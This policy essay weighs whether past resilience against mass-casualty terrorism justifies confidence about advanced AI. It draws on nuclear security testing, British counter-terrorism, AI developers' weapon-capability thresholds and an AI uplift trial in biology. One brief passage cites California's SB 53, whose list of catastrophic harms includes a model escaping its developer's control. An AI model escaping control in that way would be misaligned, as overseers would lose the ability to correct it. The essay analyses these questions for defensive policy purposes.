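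American regulators instead give each plant a design-basis threat. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* defines this as the most severe attack the plant's guards must be able to repel. The public version, in the eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, describes well-trained attackers "willing to kill or be killed". They may strike from several directions, with automatic weapons, explosives and help from an insider. Most plants must also prepare for truck bombs, boat bombs and cyberattacks. The number of attackers that plants must plan for is secret. A plant must meet this standard even if the area around it has been peaceful.

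The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* describes how inspectors test a nuclear plant's guards with mock attacks. The plant gets advance notice so that one set of guards can protect it while another takes part in the exercise. Inspectors study the security plan, look for weak points and design a commando-style raid to exploit them. A specially trained team then carries out the raid, using laser equipment instead of live ammunition, and tries to reach and "destroy" the machinery that keeps the reactor safe. Each plant was tested about once every eight years before September 2001, and has been tested once every three years since 2004.

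By 1998 the regulator had tested 57 plants, and the guards at 27 of them had failed to stop mock attackers from simulating a meltdown, according to Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*. Edwin Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a long-standing critic of the regulator. In 2025 only two of 33 exercises were ineffective and one was marginal, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. The guards have probably improved more than these figures show, because the mock attackers became more formidable after 2001.

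The exercises, like the test weapons at airport checkpoints, exposed failures that could not have been found by studying real attacks, because none had been recorded. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has told its commissioners that the exercises also reveal weaknesses that inspectors cannot see in a plant's security documents.

However, a regulator can specify the wrong attacker. According to NEI Magazine, nuclear plants in the 1990s had to be able to defeat three attackers, helped by an insider who gave them information but did not fight. The hijackers of September 2001 worked in four teams of four or five. The regulator later assumed a larger force, but Lyman notes that it has never required plants to defend themselves against airliners or drones.

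The regulator is now relaxing this system. In April its commissioners decided to stop running the mock attacks after the current three-year cycle and instead observe exercises that the plants run themselves (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). In June the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) proposed dropping the minimum of ten armed responders per site and letting plants rely on the police for part of their armed response, or for all of it with the commission's approval. Lyman objects in UCS's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* that other duties could delay the police and that they lack the training to fight such attackers.

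The proposed rule would save the industry and the regulator about $50 million a year, including savings from unrelated changes such as simpler drug testing. Suppose that a successful attack would cost $200 billion, roughly Japan's official estimate for the Fukushima disaster. The rule would then be worth having only if it raised the yearly chance of a successful attack, anywhere in the country, by less than

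$50 million / $200 billion = 1 in 4,000

No record of past attacks could reveal a change that small, but a demanding mock attack could at least show whether the police arrive in time. That is a reason to keep the tests independent while the rules are changing.

### Britain's counter-terrorism strategy

Britain has had a separate strategy for terrorism, called CONTEST, since 2003. It has four strands. Under Pursue, police and intelligence officers find and stop plotters. Prevent is meant to keep people from becoming terrorists or supporting them. Protect makes targets harder to attack, for example with barriers around crowded places. Prepare is meant to save lives and speed recovery when an attack succeeds.

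The Home Secretary leads the UK's counter-terrorism work. A joint centre of analysts assesses the threat, and an operations centre in London brings police and intelligence teams together. Police can hold a terrorism suspect for up to 14 days without charge, compared with four days for other serious crimes. Ministers can restrict where suspected terrorists live and whom they meet, even without a conviction. Counter-terrorism policing has its own grant of more than £1 billion a year, about 5 per cent of police funding in England and Wales.

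That share would be hard to justify by counting deaths. The Home Office's *Counter-terrorism strategy (CONTEST) 2023* (2023) records nine attacks in the previous five years, which killed six people. Even including the 36 people terrorists killed in 2017, terrorism accounted for only about 1 per cent of homicides in Britain over the whole period. But police and intelligence agencies had disrupted 39 late-stage plots since March 2017, and a single success could have killed dozens. Because the severity of attacks is heavy-tailed, the government is paying mainly to avoid the worst years.

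CONTEST is less separate from everyday services than its budget and powers suggest. The Home Office found that the threat now comes mostly from individuals and small groups outside any terrorist network, who give investigators fewer leads. It therefore promised to connect counter-terrorism better with health care, schools, social services and the criminal justice system. Prevent already depends on people such as teachers to refer cases, as in Southport. In July 2026 the government set up a cross-departmental taskforce to strengthen the programme, according to Civil Service World's *Home Office creates cross-government taskforce to bolster Prevent programme* (2026).

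### Capability thresholds at AI developers

AI developers' usage policies forbid fraud, harassment and many other uses, and their abuse teams act against users who break the rules. Developers have written separate frameworks for catastrophic risks, which depend on what a model can do, whether or not anyone has misused it.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that severe risks need a "radically different mitigation approach" because developers cannot wait to see the harm before deciding how to prevent it. They propose testing a model for dangerous capabilities against a threshold set in advance. If the model might cross it, the developer adds safeguards, and a team of testers tries to defeat them. The testers get advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, to make up for the much greater effort a real attacker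 might put in.

Two other developers have published thresholds that cover both biological and chemical weapons. The table paraphrases those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and those that Anthropic adopted in 2026.

| Developer | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The model gives meaningful help to novices with basic technical training in creating a known threat | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without human involvement |
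| Anthropic | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | The model significantly helps a capable group, such as a moderately funded team with experts, to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19 |

In 2025, Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT agent. Both acted as a precaution, without proof that their models would enable a novice to make a weapon. If an abuse team banned customers on evidence this thin, the company would lose many honest ones, but it can reasonably add a filter for dangerous biology on a suspicion. The weakness of this approach is that each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its models have crossed them.

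California has put a similar distinction into law. SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few things:

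- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- escape the control of its developer or user

The definition depends on the kind of failure as well as the number of victims. The Tumbler Ridge shooting had too few victims to qualify. But a shooting that killed 60 people wouldn't qualify either, even if the gunman had planned it with a chatbot, because he would have used ordinary weapons and pulled the trigger himself. Abuse teams and the police are left to handle such cases.

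The same employees often work on both everyday crime and mass-casualty threats. Anthropic has one threat intelligence team for seven kinds of harm, from scams to biological misuse. Shah and colleagues include monitoring users and restricting access among their safeguards against severe misuse. Developers have separate rules for deciding when a model needs protection, but abuse teams already do much of what that protection involves.

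### Two hijackers in plain sight

The best-known argument against separating the two kinds of work comes from the search for Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, who helped hijack American Airlines Flight 77 in September 2001.

In January 2000, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, two of the September 11 hijackers, attended a meeting of terrorists in Malaysia that the CIA was watching. In March the agency learned that al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles, but it did not tell the FBI. The two men lived in San Diego under their real names and had California driving licences, and al-Hazmi was listed in the telephone book. On 1 April 2001 a state trooper in Oklahoma stopped al-Hazmi for speeding, checked his licence, found nothing against him and wrote him a ticket.

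An FBI analyst working with the CIA grasped the significance of their visits on 21 August, and three days later both men were on the State Department's watchlist. According to Jonas and Harper, who draw on the 9/11 Commission, confusion over the rules for sharing information between intelligence and criminal investigations hampered the search. The FBI gave the job of finding al-Mihdhar to one agent, who had never had a counterterrorism lead. It marked the lead "routine", which gave him 30 days to open a case. The hijackings took place 18 days after the men were watchlisted.

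A more experienced agent, working on the criminal investigation of al-Qaeda's attack on the USS Cole, had asked to join the search. Headquarters refused because the lead came from intelligence. The 9/11 Commission later concluded that everyone involved had misunderstood the rules, and that he could have looked for al-Mihdhar as part of the Cole investigation. Jonas and Harper think a private investigator with access to commercial databases of public records could have found both men easily. Catching them might not have stopped the other 17 hijackers, though the Commission thought it could have derailed the plot.

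The separation was meant to stop investigators from using intelligence surveillance as a short cut in criminal cases, since they could get permission for it without the evidence of a crime that an ordinary warrant requires. After the attacks, Congress made it easier to share information, which helped investigators but weakened that protection.

This failure only partly supports merging the two kinds of work. The barrier kept a capable detective out of the search, but the "routine" label also did harm, because it gave an al-Qaeda suspect the priority of an everyday inquiry. In August 2001 the FBI used neither the ordinary detective methods nor the exceptional urgency that the search needed.

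### Terrorists caught by ordinary policing

Ordinary officers have sometimes stopped terrorists without knowing who they were. In December 1999 a customs inspector in Port Angeles, Washington, thought a driver coming off the ferry from Canada seemed nervous. Her colleagues opened the boot and found white powder, which they at first took for drugs. It was material for a bomb that the driver, Ahmed Ressam, had meant to set off at Los Angeles airport.

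In 2005 police in Torrance, California, investigated a series of petrol station robberies. One of the robbers had dropped his phone, which led detectives to a flat containing extremist literature and a list of targets. The men were stealing to pay for attacks on military sites and synagogues.

Members of the public have also helped. In 2006 a shop assistant in New Jersey was copying a customer's home video onto a disc when he saw footage of men firing guns and shouting about holy war, and he told the police. A jury later convicted five men of conspiring to kill soldiers at Fort Dix, though critics argue that the FBI's paid informants helped advance the plot.

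In a 2010 study, Kevin Strom and colleagues reviewed 86 American plots from 1999 to 2009. They found that observations by law enforcement or the public led to the discovery of more than 80 per cent of the failed plots. "Law enforcement" includes the FBI, so the figure does not measure what local police achieved on their own.

Research on how terrorists prepare suggests why local officers encounter them. Brent Smith, a criminologist at the University of Arkansas, found that almost half of the terrorists he studied lived within 30 miles of their targets. Many also commit lesser crimes first. In 2016 Rajan Basra and colleagues at King's College London cited an estimate that petty crime, such as theft, drug dealing and loan fraud, had helped finance up to 40 per cent of terrorist plots in Europe.

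Solving one of these crimes can interrupt a plot, as it might have done with Aum Shinrikyo. Suppose that the police solve a quarter of robberies. A group that commits ten has a chance of

1 − 0.75^10 ≈ 0.94

of being caught for at least one, if the chances are independent. A group that needs only one robbery has a 25 per cent chance. A group that pays for its attack out of its wages commits no robberies for the police to solve.

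Ordinary policing is therefore likely to catch plotters who are poor or careless, or who need supplies they can't buy legally. If the FBI was right about Bruce Ivins, he committed no theft for the police to investigate.

### What the division of work proves

The existence of a separate institution is weak evidence about the threat it deals with, because governments have many reasons to create one. Special powers need special safeguards, secret intelligence needs cleared staff, and ministers like to show that someone is in charge. Institutions can also disappear for reasons unrelated to the threat. According to Lyman, the American nuclear regulator is abolishing the security office it set up after September 2001. The regulator's recent changes follow a presidential order to reduce unnecessary burdens on the industry, so closing the office doesn't show that attacks on reactors are no longer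 a special problem, just as founding it didn't show that they were.

The reasons practitioners give for having separate institutions are better evidence than the separation itself. Nuclear inspectors and AI developers both say they cannot wait for attacks to find out where a defence is weak. The mock attacks support this, since nearly half of the nuclear plants tested by 1998 failed even though the record of real attacks showed no failures. This is a good reason to set standards in advance and test defences against them, but it does not show that everyday defences contribute nothing.

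The old design-basis threat relied on other institutions. A plant's guards had to be ready for only three attackers, partly because officials assumed that the intelligence services would detect a larger conspiracy before it reached the gate.

Suppose that ordinary policing and public reports stop 80 per cent of plots, and that specialised defences stop 90 per cent of the rest. Then 2 per cent of plots succeed (0.2 × 0.1). Without the everyday defences, 10 per cent would succeed, five times as many, so the everyday defences would be valuable even though nobody would want to rely on them alone. They would help less against the worst attacks if the plotters skilled enough to defeat specialised defences are also the ones ordinary police rarely notice.

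Britain has the records to replace the invented 80 per cent with a real figure. The Home Office could publish, without naming anyone, whether the first lead in each of the 39 plots disrupted since March 2017 came from a relative, a local officer investigating another crime, or an intelligence agency. If most came from intelligence agencies, the case for relying on everyday defences would be much weaker than the American examples suggest.

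## Whether past resilience is evidence about advanced AI

Mass-casualty attacks were rare over a long period when both everyday and specialised defences were in place. Whether that record justifies confidence about advanced AI depends on why the attacks were rare and whether AI will change that reason.

### Many defences or one chokepoint

The best-known case for resilience is *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), in which Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan compare AI with electricity and the internet and cite the history of software security as grounds for optimism. They argue that developers cannot build a model that nobody can misuse, because a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether a marketer or a fraudster will send it. They conclude that the main defences, such as email filters and checks on people who order DNA, must work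 at later stages of an attack.

Kapoor and Narayanan contrast this with nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI. A government might license developers or ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They call nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single barrier. If someone steals a model or finds a much cheaper way to train one, that barrier fails everywhere at once, and a society that relied on it may have no other defences ready.

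Kapoor and Narayanan's May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute applies the argument to biology. An attacker who gets good advice from a model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can make these harder to obtain by requiring companies to screen DNA orders, tracking dangerous materials and paying trusted experts to look for gaps in the controls. Kapoor and Narayanan stress that these defences require money and planning, and they think the US federal government has done a poor job of providing either. They do not claim that existing defences are enough. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central.

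Resilience and nonproliferation overlap. A DNA supplier that turns away a suspicious customer is practising nonproliferation of DNA, and an attacker can get round it by finding one careless supplier. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) likewise includes prevention in its strategy, alongside detection, attribution and response. The better argument for screening DNA orders is that few people buy synthetic DNA, so checking them inconveniences far fewer honest users than restricting a general-purpose AI model would.

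Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that attackers have the advantage in biology and critical infrastructure. A pathogen can spread faster than anyone can develop and distribute a vaccine, and power and water operators often leave software flaws unpatched for years. They proposed keeping dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding the files that make up a model and building safeguards into models. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, add that AI may improve much faster than anyone can build physical defences against disease.

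The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the most general argument against relying on past success. In a 2019 paper, he compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (a mixture of good and harm). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asked readers to imagine that physicists had found an easy way to make a nuclear bomb from common materials. Some people would have used it, and no government could have stopped them all.

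Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless society changes in fundamental ways. At present, police cannot reliably prevent crimes, countries cannot reliably solve global problems together, and a few people would cause mass death if they could. Bostrom did not claim to have proved the hypothesis, but thought it unreasonable to be confident that it was false. The hypothesis doesn't show that AI would make such devastation extremely likely, but it does show how a civilisation could adapt to a hundred inventions and have no defence against the next.

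The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, praises *AI as Normal Technology* and accepts that earlier technologies often caused a period of chaos before regulators caught up. But he asks what happens if the comparison with AI is wrong. As Kapoor and Narayanan describe his view, AI differs from earlier technologies because it develops abilities its makers did not foresee, which could justify stopping companies from selling dangerous models.

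In reply, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling enriched uranium, whereas the methods for building AI are widely known. They expect restrictions on models to gain a few months at most, and to become steadily more intrusive if governments try to gain more. This is a strong argument that controlling models will not work for long, but it doesn't show that resilience will work, because both policies could fail.

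### Time to prepare

Bernardi and colleagues take a middle position, combining adaptation with controls on which AI capabilities developers build and release. They do so partly because controls weaken as the cost of training models falls. By one estimate, the computing needed to train GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. But Bernardi and colleagues warn that some harms could become permanent if nobody stops them early, so a society that adapts even a little late may not recover.

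In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, explains how controls and adaptation could work together. She accepts that terrorists may eventually use AI to kill thousands or millions of people. But keeping a particular capability from terrorists means restricting more and more people as it gets cheaper. A task that needed a world-class computing centre may run on a gaming computer within a couple of years.

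Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time before a capability spreads. When the best models show what attackers will soon be able to do, governments and companies can use this time to screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment, improve disease monitoring and secure infrastructure. Toner supports briefly delaying the release of open-weight models to lengthen the buffer. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, similarly calls for layers of defence before AI can demonstrably help make biological weapons.

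Suppose a new capability reaches attackers nine months after it first appears in a leading model, and hospitals need 24 months from that first appearance to prepare for it. Hospitals will then be exposed for 15 months. If developers of open-weight models wait another six months to release them, the exposure falls to nine months, which prevents 40 per cent of the harm if attacks arrive at a steady rate. Hospitals would achieve the same result by preparing six months faster.

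The numbers are invented, but defences against biological attacks do take a long time to build. The new American policy on DNA screening, for example, will need almost a year to take full effect. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that freely available models are only a few months behind the best ones, much of the preparation has to start before anyone has demonstrated the danger. Toner says she doesn't like society's chances if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive at once.

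The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts with the backing of about 30 governments, also treats resilience as one of several layers of defence. Its experts recommend resilience partly because safeguards on models can fail. Few people in the dispute therefore want to rely on resilience alone. They disagree mostly about how much to restrict models, and for how long.

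### Errors that a society can survive

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the classic case for learning from mistakes in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. He argued that a society that allows new technologies only after they are proved safe will reject many that would have saved lives, and will spend heavily on dangers that never materialise. He thought it better to try things on a small scale, notice what goes wrong and correct it, while building up the wealth and skill to cope with surprises.

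Wildavsky discussed an objection by the philosopher Robert Goodin, who was writing about nuclear power. Goodin argued that trial and error is appropriate only if errors are likely to be small and people can recognise and correct them quickly. Card fraud, internet worms and car crashes meet those conditions, but an engineered pandemic might not. Even many successes against small, repeated harms provide little evidence about a harm whose first instance could kill millions of people.

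Kapoor and Narayanan could reply that they recommend screening and disease monitoring because these would help whatever AI turns out to do. That is a good argument for the policies, and it doesn't depend on the historical pattern continuing. But in *AI as Normal Technology* they reject estimates of catastrophic AI risk partly because there are no similar past events to base them on. If there are none, the history of phishing and internet worms can't justify much confidence that the risk is low.

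The best historical success against a potential catastrophe supports control more than resilience. No terrorist group has ever detonated a nuclear bomb, and one important reason is that enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make or steal. This success doesn't transfer easily to AI either, since a downloaded model is much easier to copy than these materials are to make or steal.

COVID-19 offers a more direct test of how society copes with something that kills many people. In *Always Account for Adaptation*, a blogger recalls being convinced in early March 2020 that Western countries would do too little and that the disease would overwhelm their hospitals. Governments and individuals then changed their behaviour drastically, and most hospitals coped. The blogger argues that people who forecast disasters often forget that everyone else will react.

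The same essay treats poor computer security as a hopeful sign. Most people take few precautions yet rarely suffer serious harm, so they could easily protect themselves better if attacks became more common. This is plausible for passwords, since a household can turn on two-step login in a minute. There are fewer easy precautions left to take against biological attacks, and a city can't quickly replace the ventilation in its schools.

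The pandemic also shows how much harm can occur even when society adapts. Scientists developed effective vaccines within a year, far faster than most experts had expected. But the World Health Organization estimated that about 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than normal. Many more would probably have died without lockdowns and vaccines, so resilience was valuable, but it did not prevent a catastrophe.

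The blogger accepts that adaptation could fail if AI capabilities are secret, sudden and concentrated in few hands. Someone planning to release a pathogen would have strong reason to keep the plan secret.

### What 25 quiet years can prove

No biological attack has killed thousands of people in the 25 years since the anthrax letters. Suppose that the chance of such an attack was the same every year, p, and that the years were independent. The chance of n years without one is

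(1 − p)^n

To find the highest value of p that is reasonably compatible with the record, statisticians often look for the one that would produce such a quiet period only 5 per cent of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n when n is large. For 25 years, the upper limit is 3/25, or 12 per cent a year. (The exact figure is 11.3 per cent.)

The limit is far too high to be reassuring. If the annual chance were 11.3 per cent, there would be a 95 per cent chance of at least one such attack in the next 25 years. Even an annual chance of 5 per cent would produce 25 years without an attack more than a quarter of the time. The record rules out very high risks, since an annual chance of 20 per cent would produce 25 years without an attack less than once in 200 times.

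The calculation gives an upper limit on the annual chance of an attack, not an estimate. We would also expect 25 years without an attack if the annual chance were one in 10,000, so the calculation doesn't support the claim that an attack is likely. It shows only that the absence of an attack so far can't settle how likely one is.

A longer record lowers the upper limit but includes years that were less like the present. Going back 50 years would reduce the limit to 6 per cent. In 1976, though, nobody could order synthetic DNA by post or ask a computer program for help with an experiment. If AI models have recently changed who can carry out an attack, only the years since then are relevant. After one year without such an attack, the exact upper limit is 95 per cent, which rules out almost nothing.

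### How AI could change the risk

Since counting quiet years reveals so little, it is more useful to break the risk into parts and ask how AI might affect each one. The expected number of deaths a year is

capable people × chance that each tries × chance of success × deaths per success

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, use a similar model to judge whether an AI developer's safeguards are good enough. They multiply the expected number of attempts by the average chance that an attempt succeeds and by the damage from each success. The chance of success depends on how much time the attacker is willing to put in. Safeguards on the AI model waste some of that time. Societal resilience makes attempts less likely to succeed or reduces the damage when they do.

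The table uses invented numbers for a biological attack. In the second column, AI increases the number of capable people tenfold and doubles each of the other three factors. In the third, society responds with defences that halve the chance of success and cut the deaths from each successful attack by 90 per cent.

| | Before AI | AI helps attackers | Society adds new defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable people | 20,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
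| Chance that each one tries in a given year | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 10 per cent | 20 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Deaths per successful attack | 50,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected deaths a year | 100 | 8,000 | 400 |

The new defences prevent 95 per cent of the expected deaths, but the risk is still four times as high as it was before AI. Kapoor and Narayanan write that whatever defences work against existing bioterrorism will also work against attackers who use AI. The defences may stop the same share of attempts as before, but in this example AI leads to 20 times as many attempts, so 20 times as many would get through.

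AI could increase the number of capable people by helping those without scientific training do work that once required it. It might also raise the average chance that a capable person tries. Most people who can now make a dangerous pathogen have spent years in a profession with a strong norm against doing so, and some have passed background checks. Newcomers who learned from a chatbot would have done neither. Some people who once gave up because an attack seemed impossible might also decide to try. Clymer and colleagues hold the number of attempts fixed, so their model would miss both effects.

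AI could also reduce the risk by helping laboratories develop vaccines sooner and DNA suppliers recognise dangerous orders. A developer's abuse team might also notice an attacker who would otherwise have worked unobserved. Scientists' use of Claude on dangerous pathogens and toxins came to light because Anthropic could see what they were doing. That use intensified the debate over slowing AI, according to *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026).

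Even a large increase in the risk might go unnoticed for years. In the second column of the table, attacks succeed about once every 12 or 13 years, compared with once every 500 years before. At that rate, there would still be a 43 per cent chance of a decade without a successful attack. Such a decade would seem to vindicate people who trusted existing defences over those who had expected a catastrophe.

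### What limited Aum Shinrikyo

AI could remove much of society's protection if attacks have been rare because they are difficult, but that protection is more likely to last if they have been rare because defences work. Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin, provides evidence for both explanations.

The sect tried several times between 1990 and 1995 to kill people with botulinum toxin or anthrax, but there is no record that these attempts harmed anyone. In the summer of 1993, members sprayed a liquid containing anthrax bacteria from the roof of a building in Tokyo, and neighbours complained about the smell. Years later, scientists found that the bacteria were a harmless strain used in animal vaccines.

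The 1993 attack failed because the sect was incompetent, so its failure is not evidence that Tokyo was resilient. There were no victims for doctors to treat, and the authorities did not realise at the time that anyone had attempted a biological attack.

The sarin attack, by contrast, could have killed many more people if the sarin had been purer and the sect had had a better way of spreading it. The sect had planned to produce the nerve agent in huge quantities, but it destroyed most of its stock for fear of a raid after a newspaper reported that police had found signs of sarin near its compound. In March 1995 it hurriedly made a new, impure batch. Members carried it onto trains in plastic bags, which they punctured with umbrellas.

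Complaints from neighbours, police work and a newspaper report had therefore made the weapon less deadly, though they did not prevent the attack. The difficulty of the chemistry and biology limited the sect, and so did having to hide from the police. AI could directly reduce the technical difficulty. It would do less about the need to hide, although an attacker who finishes in a month gives the police less time than one who takes five years.

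Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed former members of the sect for a 2011 study. They compared the threat from such groups to Russian roulette, because most attempts do no harm but an occasional one could be deadly. The comparison fits the sect's record. Its biological attacks were incompetent, so they are weak evidence of how Tokyo would have coped with a competent one.

### A trial with 153 novices

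The technical difficulty is easier to study than the motives of terrorists, because researchers can give people AI models and watch them work in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes such a trial, held in the summer of 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet and leading AI models or the internet alone. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted tasks that together represent the main steps in producing a virus from its genetic material.

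The models made no significant difference to how many people completed the core set of tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, though a gap of that size could be due to chance.

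This is the best public evidence that practical skill was still a serious barrier in 2025. In both groups, more than nine in ten people failed, even though the models already did well on written tests of laboratory knowledge. The result supports Kapoor and Narayanan's point that good advice is only one of the things an attacker needs.

But nine successes are too few to measure the effect of AI precisely. The 95 per cent range for the ratio between the two success rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the trial cannot rule out that AI nearly tripled a novice's chances. The trial also didn't test people with some scientific training, or a group like Aum Shinrikyo that could spend years and a lot of money.

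The models have also improved greatly since then. Scharfman and Strahle report that AI now outperforms experts on tests of laboratory troubleshooting, which is close to the kind of help the novices needed. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached its lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which covers help with known types of weapon. In November the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers help with new types.

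Both judgements come from the company that sells the models, and neither includes an estimate of how often a novice would succeed in a real laboratory. Researchers could find out by repeating the 2025 trial with the same tasks and current models. If 20 or 30 per cent of novices with AI completed the core tasks, a trial of the same size would probably detect the change. Lack of skill would be a much weaker barrier at that success rate than it was for most of the past 25 years, and controls on DNA and other materials would have to compensate.
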